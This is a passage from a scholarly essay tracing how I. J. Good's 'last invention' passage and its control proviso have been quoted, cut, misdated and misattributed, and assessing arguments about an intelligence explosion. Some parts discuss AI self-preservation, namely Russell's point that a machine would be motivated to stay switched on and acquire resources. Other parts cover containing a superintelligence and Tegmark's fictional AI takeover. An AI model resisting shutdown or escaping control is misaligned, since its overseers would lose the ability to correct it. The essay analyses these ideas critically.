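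The Omegas don't rely on the proviso either. They don't know how the machine's goals will change as it improves itself, so they keep it in a room with no internet connection and let it send messages and documents to only one computer. They run the transcription software it writes inside a sealed virtual machine and wipe everything after each file. They give up a plan to sell computer games, worth perhaps $10 billion, because the games would have to run outside the seal. Good's proviso requires the machine to cooperate and explain how to control it. The Omegas treat Prometheus as a perfect oracle on every other subject, but they dare not trust what it says about its own control. A later section of Tegmark's book is titled "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

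Good's word "need" also allows for people to keep working on inventions long after they have to, as they do in the story. Prometheus invents better computer hardware, but the Omegas won't let it run a robotic factory. Instead, the Omegas hire leading scientists and engineers and send them reports written by Prometheus, which they pass off as the work of colleagues at other sites. The scientists test and master the ideas, and believe that they are doing research.

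*Prometheus Wired*, Leonardo Impett's review of Tegmark's book for New Left Review, prints only the "last invention" sentence. It drops the opening "Thus" but keeps the proviso, so readers can see that Good's claim was conditional. They can't see why the machine would be the last invention, because Impett gives the definition and the explosion in neither Good's words nor Good's order. Impett had little patience with "apocalyptic news stories" about AI, so the proviso is useful even to writers who don't want to raise an alarm.

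### Quotations taken from quotations

A 2017 course page at Roanoke College lists quotations for students, including the "last invention" claim, which it credits to Good, "from 'Our Final Invention' by James Barrat". The page keeps Barrat's ellipsis, placed after the closing quotation mark, but omits the sentence he restored. The proviso appears only in Barrat's paraphrase, that "the machine will have to tell us itself", which is credited to Barrat.

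The list also misattributes other lines. It credits Good with his opening sentence but credits Barrat with the line about replacing "survival" with "extinction", which was Good's correction of himself. A student would take this for a disagreement between two writers, with Barrat correcting a hopeful Good. The list also credits Barrat with Vinge's criticism that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. It names Barrat's book honestly but still misleads, because the book quotes many other people.

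Policy writing has a fuller example, from a contest for short arguments about the dangers of AI. An entrant from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, offered the passage as a ready-made paragraph for "policy makers and tech executives". The entrant kept everything except the references, including the two sentences on science fiction. There was a longer version with commentary and a shorter one, and the entrant suggested stopping after the quotation for anyone in a hurry, so even the shortest version includes the proviso.

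The commentary takes Good's "this point" to include the problem of control, the broader of the two possible readings. It then says that history has proved Good right because far more people now take the concern seriously, and quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on how researchers used to roll their eyes at the idea of general machine intelligence. This argument is weak because the people who now share the concern could all be mistaken. Their growing number shows that the concern has become respectable, which may well impress a policy maker.

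### Russell on what writers leave out

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell first quotes Good's sentence on the survival of man, which Barrat had complained was missing. He suggests that the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War had alarmed Good. He then quotes the passage with the proviso and the first of the two sentences on science fiction. Bostrom's extract doesn't include the science fiction sentence, so Russell must have had a fuller text.

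Russell says that Good becomes "more circumspect" as the paper proceeds. This description fits only the first few pages, where Good moves from the opening sentence to the proviso and then to the machine's uncertain value. Near the end, in the forecast sentence, Good repeats the "last invention" claim with no condition.

Russell calls the passage "a staple of any discussion of superintelligent AI", and adds that "the caveats at the end are usually left out". Among the books and articles here, that had been a fair description a few years earlier, but it no longer was when he wrote. Kurzweil, Chalmers, Philosophical Disquisitions and Yudkowsky all ended the quotation at the comma, before the proviso, between 2005 and 2013. Since then, Bostrom, Connolly and colleagues, Tegmark and Impett had all kept the proviso. Roanoke College had left it out, but was copying from Barrat. These are only a handful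 of texts, and people could still copy the older web pages, so Russell may have been right about the internet at large.

Growing interest in controlling AI probably explains part of the change, but it can't explain all of it. Yudkowsky and MIRI cared about control as much as anyone, yet they used the short version.

Russell also repairs a weakness in Good's argument by explaining why the machine would improve itself, not just how it could. Better hardware and software would help a machine achieve almost any definite objective, so it has a reason to improve itself. It doesn't need to be egotistical, as the machine in Good's story is. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to stay switched on and to acquire money and computing power. Russell expects this to bring it into conflict with people, so the motive that makes the explosion more likely also makes the machine less likely to be docile.

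Russell is more cautious about "unquestionably". He says that nobody can prove the explosion must happen, since each improvement might be harder to make than the one before, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle. He argues, though, that if a superhuman machine became unable to raise its own intelligence, human designers would have reached their limit sooner. This reply isn't decisive, because people might manage to build a machine only somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and that machine might then improve itself only a little.

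Russell's disagreement with the proviso is about timing, though he doesn't put it that way. He writes that if an intelligence explosion begins before people can control a machine that is only slightly superhuman, they will have "no time left" to solve the control problem. On his account, the finished machine's instructions for controlling it would come too late unless people had already learned to control a weaker one.

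### The phrase without the passage

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is now understood without the paragraph it came from. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used it in the title of a policy report, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. This threshold is lower than Good's, because AI could substitute for a researcher without surpassing anyone. They also describe a more definite result than Good, who said only that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

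MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which preparations can wait. Good's proviso is an extreme case of waiting, because it leaves the question of control to a machine that doesn't exist yet. Waiting may suit some problems, since a more intelligent adviser could help with them, but it doesn't suit the problem of making that adviser trustworthy.

### The quotations compared

The table shows which parts of the passage each quoter kept, numbered as before: 1 is the definition, 2 the explosion, 3 the references, 4 the "last invention" claim, 5 the proviso and 6 the two sentences on science fiction. No quoter in the table kept the references, and the last column mentions them only where the quoter marked the omission.

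| Year | Quoter | Parts kept | Kind of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Clarke | 4 | silent, before the proviso (unless he used another text by Good) |
| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | 1, 2, 4, 5 and most of the forecast sentence | marked, between the proviso and the forecast; silent, before Good's reason for the forecast |
| 2003 | Vinge, annotated text | 1, 2, 4, 5 and most of the forecast sentence | as in 1993, but also marked at the references |
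| 2005 | Kurzweil | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| 2010 | Chalmers | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| 2012 | Philosophical Disquisitions | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| 2013 | Barrat | 1, 2, 4; later 4 and 5 | marked, before the proviso, which he then restores |
| 2014 | Bostrom, on Bookmate | 1, 2, 4, 5 | stops at the end of Good's sentence |
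| 2015 | Connolly and colleagues | 1, 2, 4, 5 | stops at the end of Good's sentence |
| 2015 | Yampolskiy | 1, most of 2 | silent, before "left far behind" |
| 2017 | Tegmark | 1, 2, 4, 5 | stops at the end of Good's sentence |
| 2017 | Roanoke College | 4 | marked, before the proviso |
| 2018 | Impett | 4, 5 | leaves out "Thus"; stops at the end of Good's sentence |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | 1, 2, 4, 5, first sentence of 6 | stops at the end of a sentence |
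| undated | *BOOK DRAFT* | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| undated | MIRI | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| undated | organism.earth | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| undated | History of Information | 1, 2, 4 | silent, before the proviso |
| undated | *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* | 1, 2, 4, 5 | marked, at the references |
| undated | Contest entry for policy makers | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | runs to the end of the passage |

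## Wrong dates, wrong credits and altered wording

Writers date Good's paper to 1964, 1965 or 1966, and there is a reason for each year. Most use 1965, the copyright year of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Vinge's source list, the entry for Good on the reference site BibBase, and Virginia Tech's note on the 2005 reprint all give that year.

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, Yampolskiy and the contest entry for policy makers all date Good's article to 1966. Stafforini gives the usual page numbers, 31 to 88. The year probably comes from the publisher's website. Anyone who imports the citation from there would get 1966 without seeing the book.

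Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* has the earliest year in its title. It reproduces Good's note on the history of the text, so 1964 presumably refers to the amended version.

| Date | What happened | Who dates the paper this way |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Good gives a talk at a conference in Los Angeles | – |
| January 1963 | He gives another at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute | – |
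| April 1963 | He finishes the first draft | – |
| May 1964 | He finishes the amended version | flyingpenguin |
| 1965 | Copyright year of the volume | Vinge, Barrat, Bostrom and most others |
| 1 January 1966 | Date on the publisher's web page | Stafforini's bibliography, Yampolskiy, the contest entry |

None of these records establishes the month of issue. The publisher's date of 1 January 1966 may be a placeholder, since databases often fill in 1 January when they have only a year. That day was a Saturday and a public holiday in New York, where Academic Press had its office. The volume may have come out late enough in 1965 for the publisher to count it with the 1966 books, or the database may be wrong.

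Citing the paper as 1965 or 1966 does little harm, because the volume and page numbers lead to the same chapter. At worst, a reader who sees both "Good 1965" and "Good 1966" will look for a second paper. Treating the year of publication as the year Good wrote the paper or had the idea is a more serious mistake.

### Two coincidences that disappear

Yampolskiy writes that Good, Minsky and von Neumann all published on self-improving machines, "interestingly in the same year, 1966". But von Neumann died in 1957, and Arthur Burks edited his posthumous 1966 book. Good had finished his text in May 1964, so only Minsky could have been writing close to 1966.

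The error matters because three people reaching similar conclusions in one year would suggest a common cause, perhaps some advance in computing in the mid-1960s. Von Neumann's words predate 1966 by at least nine years, long enough for one writer to have learned from another. He used the word "explosive" for his automata that build more complex ones, though in the lines Yampolskiy quotes he didn't mention human intelligence being left behind. A reader who thinks both men's statements date from the same year has less reason to ask whether Good had heard of this before he predicted an "explosion" in 1959.

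In November 2012 the University of Cambridge published an article about plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would study technologies that might wipe out humanity. According to the article, Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, set out his law about the growth of computing power in the same year that Good predicted his machine. Both texts have 1965 as their year of publication, but Good finished his amended version eleven months before Moore's article came out in April 1965, so he can't have based his forecast on it.

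The *I. J. Good* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records predictions about AI, gives the forecast an interval of 35 years, from 1965 to 2000. If the forecast was already in the first draft, the interval was about 37 years, but the difference is unimportant.

### The idea is older than the paper

A more serious mistake is to date the idea itself to 1965. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that Good "first pointed out" what might happen when machines boost their own intelligence, in "a memorable passage in 1965". A Guardian column reposted on the blog Subrealism (2016) also credits Good with first raising the possibility in 1965. Toon writes that Good "originated" the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1965 paper. But Good had already predicted an "explosion" in an IBM lecture with the date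 2 June 1959 on its cover.

This seems to be the most common error about the paper, and Koch's quotation helps to explain why. Good cited his three earlier works between "left far behind" and the next sentence. Koch replaces those citations with dots, which properly marks the cut but leaves out the evidence against the date he gives. The flyingpenguin post is unusual in keeping the references when it quotes the passage.

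Koch also leaves out the two sentences on science fiction, in which Good finds it curious that people make the point "so seldom" outside the genre. This implies that science-fiction writers, and perhaps a few other people, had already made the point. Good doesn't claim in the passage to be the first to make it.

Koch may still have the right person, since the obvious alternatives to the 1965 paper are Good's own earlier statements. Bostrom's wording in the Bookmate extract, "might have been the first", is safer, and he uses 1965 only to date the passage. Stafforini's website dates the paper to 1966 but also has a page with what Good said in 1959, so a reader who finds both can avoid being misled by either date alone.

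Vinge made a milder version of the mistake in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that in the 1950s "very few" people saw what was coming, gave von Neumann as his example, and placed Good in the 1960s. Good belongs in the earlier group because of his 1959 lecture.

### Who gets the credit for "singularity"

History of Information credits Good with originating "the Concept of the Technological Singularity" in 1965. The entry's text is more precise than its title, describing a concept "later known as" the singularity. It doesn't say that Good used the word, and Barrat correctly says that he didn't.

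The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site on computer chess, has almost the same wording. It says the concept "anticipates the eventual advent" of superhuman intelligence, where History of Information has "eventual existence". The wiki cites Wikipedia for that description, and History of Information may well have drawn on the same article, so the two sites shouldn't count as independent support.

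Vinge traced the word "singularity" to a tribute to von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The term suits a future that nobody can extrapolate, because in mathematics a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to any value.

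This evidence is second-hand, since Ulam was paraphrasing a friend who had died the year before. It also covers only the word and the idea of acceleration, because Ulam's paraphrase doesn't mention machines more intelligent than people. Who deserves the credit therefore depends on what "singularity" means. If it requires superhuman intelligence, as Vinge thought, Good has a strong claim to the concept, dating from 1959 at the latest. If it means that technology in general accelerates until human life changes completely, which is closer to Kurzweil's use, von Neumann has the better claim.

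### The wrong magazine and the wrong university

The Cambridge article opens with another error. It says that in 1965 Good "sat down and wrote a paper for New Scientist" and gives the title of the ultraintelligent machine paper. Good finished that paper in 1964, and it appeared in *Advances in Computers*. The writer probably confused it with "Logic of Man and Machine", which Good did publish in New Scientist in 1965.

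Unlike the choice between 1965 and 1966, this mistake could stop a reader from finding the paper. It also makes the paper seem less substantial, because few people would expect a New Scientist article to have 58 pages and 112 references.

The error spread with the article. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, on CSER's own site, has the same text. Innovation Toronto's *With so much at stake, we need to do a better job* reprints it, and Afflictor's blog post *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make* quotes the paragraph. The university had released the article under a Creative Commons licence and invited other sites to use it. The error on all four pages therefore comes from a single mistake.

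Boys Who Cried AI describes Good as a statistician at Virginia Polytechnic Institute next to a prediction dated 1965, when he was still in Oxford. The description may simply refer to the post for which Good is best known, or it may come from the 2005 reprint by his Virginia department. This is the only documented example of the error, and it does not affect anything else on the page.

### From "need ever make" to "will ever make"

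The Cambridge article also changes Good's most famous words, saying that the machine would be the "last invention" that mankind "will ever make". The article puts only "last invention" in quotation marks, so it doesn't present the rest as Good's wording, but replacing his "need" with "will" turns the claim into a prediction.

Afflictor then used the sentence as a headline and put quotation marks around all of it. The blog is quoting the university and keeps the inner quotation marks around Good's two words, but the paragraph under the headline is about Good, so a hurried reader will assume he wrote the whole line.

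All the documented cases of "will ever make" come from the Cambridge article, so this wording seems to be rare. The headline on Barrat's excerpt, about "the last thing we ever invent", also drops "need", but someone could easily have arrived at that independently.

The Cambridge paraphrase also says that the last invention leads to the intelligence explosion. Good's forecast sentence uses that order too, but the passage presents the explosion first. The article calls the explosion "exponential", though Good gave no rate of growth, and puts the machine "in the near future", though he allowed the rest of the century. It omits the proviso. It then contrasts Good's hope for "the survival of man" with newer fears that technology could end us, which makes him sound less worried than he was.

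organism.earth and flyingpenguin make a smaller change in the paper's opening sentence, where they print "ultraintelligent" as "ultra-intelligent". Both print it as one word in the passage, as Good did there and in his title. Toon's version of the opening sentence also has a space after the hyphen. Such a space often appears when someone copies a word that the printer split between two lines, so the hyphen probably came from a line break. It doesn't affect the meaning, but it can make a search for the exact sentence fail.

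### Good's words under Bostrom's name

Bostrom is the person most likely to be wrongly credited with Good's line, partly because he has used several versions of it. In Edge's 2009 collection *What Will Change Everything?*, he wrote that superintelligence would be "the last invention biological man would ever need to make", because it would by definition be much better at inventing than people are. He kept "need" but left out Good's proviso. Adding "biological" makes sense for anyone who thinks human minds might one day run on computers, since people in that form could go on inventing.

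In 2010 the World of Weird Things blog post *the last invention we would ever need…* introduced the idea with "As said by philosopher and futurist Nick Bostrom". Bostrom did say it, but a reader would naturally conclude that the idea was his. The blogger added that it might also be the last invention people would *want* to make, because it would hasten their obsolescence.

Millions of people have heard a third version in Bostrom's (2015) TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*: "Machine intelligence is the last invention that humanity will ever need to make." This wording comes from the English subtitles on the subtitling site Amara, about seven and a half minutes in. Bostrom doesn't mention Good in the talk, even when he predicts an "intelligence explosion" a minute and a half before this line. He adds "will" but keeps "need", so his version differs from "will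 ever make". The French translation also keeps the sense of need.

Bostrom's sentence has no condition, but much of the rest of the talk is about control. Near the end he says something similar to Good's proviso, that people might have to set up the explosion's starting conditions "in just the right way" to get "a controlled detonation". TED's description of the talk quotes only the "last invention" sentence and credits it to Bostrom, who did say it.

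TED's profile of Nick Bostrom misattributes the "last invention" claim, presenting it as an "ominous idea" from his book *Superintelligence*. The profile quotes Good's exact words from 1965 but omits his name and the proviso, both of which are in Bostrom's book. It appears beside the video, which had more than 4.6 million views according to one site's copy of the page, so this error has probably reached more people than any other in the paper's history.

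Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* also lists the passage under Bostrom's book without naming Good, though it includes the proviso. Bostrom names Good in the text before the quotation, so a reader who copies only the quotation leaves out Good's name. A remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth on the same Goodreads page is still attributed to him, because Bostrom put Knuth's name in the sentence itself. Roanoke College's list credited Vinge's criticism of Good to Barrat in much the same way.

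Among quotation sites, organism.earth credits Good correctly but cuts the proviso without marking the omission, while Goodreads keeps the proviso but does not credit him. QuoteProject also credits Good, and recommends the quotation for a technology conference, "to highlight the transformative potential of AI". Its explanation of the line does not mention any condition.

Separate searches for Turing and Clarke found no page that credits the line to either of them. Neither mistake seems common, though both would be natural. Accounts of Good's life usually mention Turing, and Clarke quoted the line in Playboy. Vinge and Kurzweil also printed the line, with Good's name. No documented case credits it to either of them, but nobody has searched specifically for one.

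### The missing "Meta-Golden Rule"

Vinge credited Good with an idea that may not be in print anywhere under Good's name. He called it Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The wording is Vinge's, so quoting it as Good's is a mistake, even if the idea is Good's.

Vinge brought up the rule when he imagined a world of greatly superior minds, in which beings of roughly human ability do the lesser jobs. The ordinary golden rule works partly because people can return each other's kindness. But an inferior may have nothing to offer in return, and a superior has made no promise to follow the rule. Vinge admitted that its "game-theoretic payoff" was hard to put into words and that most of his friends didn't believe in it.

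Vinge still thought the rule might have some merit. If people managed to follow it, he wrote, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Being kind to a mouse shows that a powerful mind can be kind to a weak one, though it gives nobody a way to control a superintelligence. This is fairly weak evidence about machines, because human kindness has a long evolutionary history that a machine wouldn't share. Near the end of the essay, Vinge still treats the rule as an early glimpse of the ethics such a world might need.

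Vinge's entry for the rule in his source list begins "Help! I can't find the source". He clearly remembered hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s, but his inquiries over the internet had turned up only related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", a proposed set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials. The Stine article he lists appeared in *Analog* in February 1980, too late to explain a memory from the 1960s.

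Two later searches found no source either, but many places remain unsearched. Even Good's shorter publications list has a cross-reference to an item numbered 2201, and Vinge may have heard about a remark that Good never published. The rule would suit Good, given his concern in 1965 for animals and obsolete machines. For now, the only evidence that Good proposed it is Vinge's memory of something he had heard more than twenty years earlier.

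## What the cutting changed in Good's argument

Unlike a wrong date or name, a cut can leave readers with an argument Good didn't make. The length of a cut doesn't reliably show how much it changes the argument. Dropping the sixteen-word proviso changes the meaning of the passage, while leaving out the pages on the brain, memory and meaning, which fill most of the paper, barely affects how the passage reads.

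### A promise in place of a condition

If the "last invention" sentence stops at "ever make", readers will think Good promised that people could stop inventing, whatever the machine was like. That claim is false if the machine resists control, because people will then badly need new inventions. Good's full sentence included a condition that excluded this case.

The cut doesn't affect Good's argument for the explosion, since a disobedient machine could design better machines too. But it hides that Good attached his condition to the first ultraintelligent machine, not to the explosion. Even if no explosion followed, people would still have to control a machine that far surpassed them. Readers of the short version can easily miss this and suppose that disproving the explosion also removes the danger.

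The computer scientist Toby Walsh comes close to this. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, prints the short version, with a full stop after "ever make", and then argues that runaway growth is improbable. He still expected machines of superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. Without runaway growth, he writes, AI's effect on society may be "less dramatic than either the pessimists or the optimists have predicted". That may be right about the pace of change, but Good's condition would apply to Walsh's machines as well. (Walsh's paper also shows that researchers were still making the silent cut two years after Bostrom printed the whole sentence.)

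Restoring the proviso exposes another gap in it. Good asks for docility only in the first machine, but the explosion soon replaces that machine with its successors. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt every later one. Docility could also be lost without sabotage. If each machine has a 99 percent chance of producing a docile successor, and one failure ends the line's docility, the chance that the whole line is still docile falls to about half after 69 generations. Good may have assumed that the first machine would explain how to control the rest, but he doesn't say so.

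### A warning in place of a recommendation

Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early, so his proviso was a condition on something he recommended. Bostrom and Tegmark kept the proviso but, in the texts compared earlier, quoted the passage without that opening sentence. Their readers will probably mistake Good for an early advocate of caution.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the opening sentence, but his practical advice does. If survival depends on early construction, taking longer to make the machine docile leaves people exposed for longer to whatever danger Good had in mind, while building it sooner leaves less time to work on control. Good calls for both early construction and control, but never says how much delay would be worth accepting. The passage alone omits the need for speed, and Virginia Tech's abstract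 alone omits the need for control.

The difference matters when people cite Good in support of a policy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites his paper for the idea that AI systems might design ever-better successors, then asks governments to find ways to "pace and constrain" the automation of AI research. That request is consistent with the "last invention" passage but conflicts with the opening sentence of Good's paper. The conflict is only with his 1965 view. By the time he wrote the "extinction" note, he would probably have wanted constraints too, though he doubted that competing countries would accept them.

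### A timeless claim in place of a missed date

The passage has no date, so its readers don't learn that Good expected the machine before 2001. They may think he made a purely conditional claim, which the passing of time could not prove wrong.

Good was a Bayesian, so it is fair to use Bayesian reasoning to judge how much the missed date should count against him. He said only that the machine was "more probable than not". Suppose he meant 60 percent, and a sceptic of the time said 5 percent. The machine's failure to appear had a 40 percent chance on Good's figure and a 95 percent chance on the sceptic's, so it should shift a neutral judge's odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.95 / 0.40, about 2.4. This is evidence against Good, but a single miss of this kind doesn't discredit a forecaster. The stronger evidence against him is that the machines of 2000 were nowhere near what he described.

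This evidence bears on Good's judgement about how hard the first machine would be to build. The passage is about what the machine would do afterwards, so leaving out the forecast does not harm the argument. But readers lose a good reason to be careful with Good's confidence elsewhere, including his "unquestionably".

### Any AI in place of a neural net

Without the rest of the paper, the passage seems to apply to any kind of AI, and it mostly does. Good defined his machine by what it can do, so the argument works for a machine made of neural nets, logical rules or anything else. He was also unsure of his own design, and allowed that a machine with reliable components might not need ultraparallel working, because the brain may need so many parts partly to make up for unreliable neurons.

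The neural-net route makes the proviso less strange, however. Good argued that engineers wouldn't have to solve all the problems of meaning before they built the machine, because a neural net could learn meanings much as a child does. They would then have a working machine they didn't fully understand, and it would make sense to ask it for help. Good also wanted the machine to be very good at ordinary language, partly so that "later the machine will be able to teach the instructor rapidly". He doesn't connect this remark with the proviso, but how to keep the machine under control would be an obvious first thing for it to teach.

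The same route makes the explosion a little less certain, because a machine that learned its abilities through training might not know how they work. Yampolskiy (2017) makes this point about people in *The Singularity May Be Near*, saying that they have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Good could correctly answer that his machine is by definition better at such problems than any person, but it still might not solve this one.

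### A starting point with no way to reach it

The passage begins with a machine that is already ultraintelligent and gives no argument for how engineers would get that far. A reader who has never seen the "double the cost" step may suppose that Good expected a machine of ordinary human intelligence to set off the explosion by itself.

Walsh attacks a claim of that sort. He sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, and he objects that advocates of the singularity assume people are intelligent enough to start the process. In the quoted passage, Good avoids this objection by assuming the first machine, without trying to prove that anyone can build it. To meet the objection in the full paper, he would have to answer that doubling the budget turns an ordinary machine into an ultraintelligent one, which he called only "fairly probable". This cut makes him look better because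 it removes one of the weakest steps in the paper.

The remaining omissions don't affect the argument. Without the three references, readers date the idea too late, and without the remarks on science fiction, they don't see that Good acknowledged other people had written about it.

### From a better machine to an explosion

Without the proviso and the "last invention" claim, Good's only inference is that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, so there would be an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that Good only implies that this process would repeat.

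Even with the repetition made explicit, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose we can measure intelligence with a single number, and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100. In one possible future, each new machine gains half as much as the one before, so the gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. In another, each new machine is 50 percent more intelligent than its designer.

| Generations after the first machine | Gains that halve | Gains of 50 percent |
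|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 225 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 337.5 |
| 5 | 196.9 | 759.4 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 5,766.5 |

Every machine in both columns designs a better machine, as Good said it could. But if each gain is half the one before, which is a *k* of one half in Yudkowsky's terms, the total never passes 200, while gains of 50 percent correspond to a *k* of 1.5 and the total grows without limit. Walsh also uses halving gains to argue that a system might improve itself forever and never double its original intelligence. The two cases can't be told apart at the first generation, because the machines score 150 in both.

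Part of Good's conclusion, that human intelligence would be "left far behind", holds with or without an explosion, because his definition already requires the first machine to "far surpass" everyone. If the most intelligent human scores 20, people are far behind when that machine appears, and even if each gain is half the previous one, the machines end up with almost ten times the human score. The argument doesn't establish that the gap would keep growing.

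Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually passes any number. He is right that diminishing returns don't prove there is a ceiling, but growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to be an explosion. If the gains follow Yampolskiy's series, as 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on, the score passes 200 at the fourth generation but takes nearly 37 million generations to pass 1,000.

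Good also doesn't say how long a generation would take. At 50 percent per generation, the score in the table reaches 5,766.5 in ten months if each machine takes a month to design, and in a century if each takes ten years. Ord calls this interval the generation time and shows that if it never drops below some minimum, intelligence can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. If it halves with every generation, even a fixed gain of one point each time is enough to make intelligence infinite in a finite time. Ord doesn't expect generation times to shrink to zero. Good's argument requires generations short enough for people to notice a sudden change, but it doesn't require infinite intelligence.

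### Whether the rest of the paper helps

The full paper does not show which kind of growth to expect. "Double the cost" is a very favourable claim about returns, but it covers only the step from an ordinary machine to an ultraintelligent one. It could be true even if every later step were harder than the last.

Good also describes a selfish machine that improves itself by "acquiring new equipment". In Yampolskiy's terms, acquiring equipment isn't enough, because a computer with more memory performs better but doesn't get better at improving itself. For that, it would have to invent a better kind of memory. Good writes that the machine could "gradually" become unrecognisable, which fits oddly with the explosion he describes a few lines earlier.

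Good's figure for computer speed doesn't show that an explosion would follow either. A millionfold advantage over the brain is huge, but the machine gets it only once, not again with each generation. He declines to guess how the later machines would work, which is sensible but leaves him no basis for saying how much better each would be. The passage therefore contains his whole case for the explosion, and the rest of the paper adds no support for "unquestionably".

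### Chess, drugs and diminishing returns

A January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, disputes Good's word "unquestionably". The writer asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. If a machine's skill at design depended on its intelligence in the same way, that intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The writer finds this very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

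This objection applies to the whole paper as well as to the paragraph, because Good answers it in neither. But the chess evidence is weaker than it looks. Ord notes that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. An extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, and an extra 400 multiplies them by ten. The programs whose Elo ratings rose in a straight line therefore improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

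This problem affects Good's supporters too, since they can't claim exponential growth in intelligence without saying what scale they mean. But switching from a scale to its logarithm doesn't change whether the gains in the table have a limit. The 50 percent gains become equal steps, which still add up without limit, and the halving gains still have a ceiling.

The most detailed attack comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Good only as far as "left far behind". He then gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow fast for long:

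- Sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster.
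- Energy, materials and the laws of physics all set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The last of these relies partly on chess and Go ratings, so Ord's remark about scales applies to it. The decline in drug discovery is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because a count of approved drugs is a very natural measure.

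Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that sending better fishers doesn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the pond. But Good's argument is about fishers who improve with every catch, so it depends on whether they improve faster than the pond empties, which the comparison alone can't show.

Thorstad also considers two later attempts to fill the gap in Good's argument. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would give growth like that in the right-hand column of the table. As evidence, he compared Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still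 available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

Bostrom went further and suggested that improvement might become easier as the machine became more intelligent. He pointed to the steady doubling of chip performance, which he assumed took roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that the effort needed to sustain it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. That is strong evidence against Bostrom's assumption, though it concerns research by people, who didn't become eighteen times better at research over that period.

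Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than any in Good's paper, namely that rapid growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Good gave no rate of growth and no final level of intelligence. Someone could accept all five of Thorstad's reasons and still believe that machines will far surpass people and then improve somewhat further, but they would have to give up Good's word "unquestionably", and probably "explosion" too.

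### Bodies and civilisations

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published a well-known essay arguing against the intelligence explosion. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, quotes Good's passage to the end of the proviso but omits the references. Chollet therefore quoted more of the passage than Walsh or Thorstad did, although he objects to the explosion, not to Good's views on control.

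In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky quotes much of Chollet's essay and answers it point by point. Chollet argues against a "seed AI" slightly more intelligent than people, which designs better AIs and quickly leaves people behind. The machine in the passage he quotes from Good is somewhat different, because it *far* surpasses people from the start. Good addresses this difference in his "double the cost" step, which doesn't appear in Chollet's essay.

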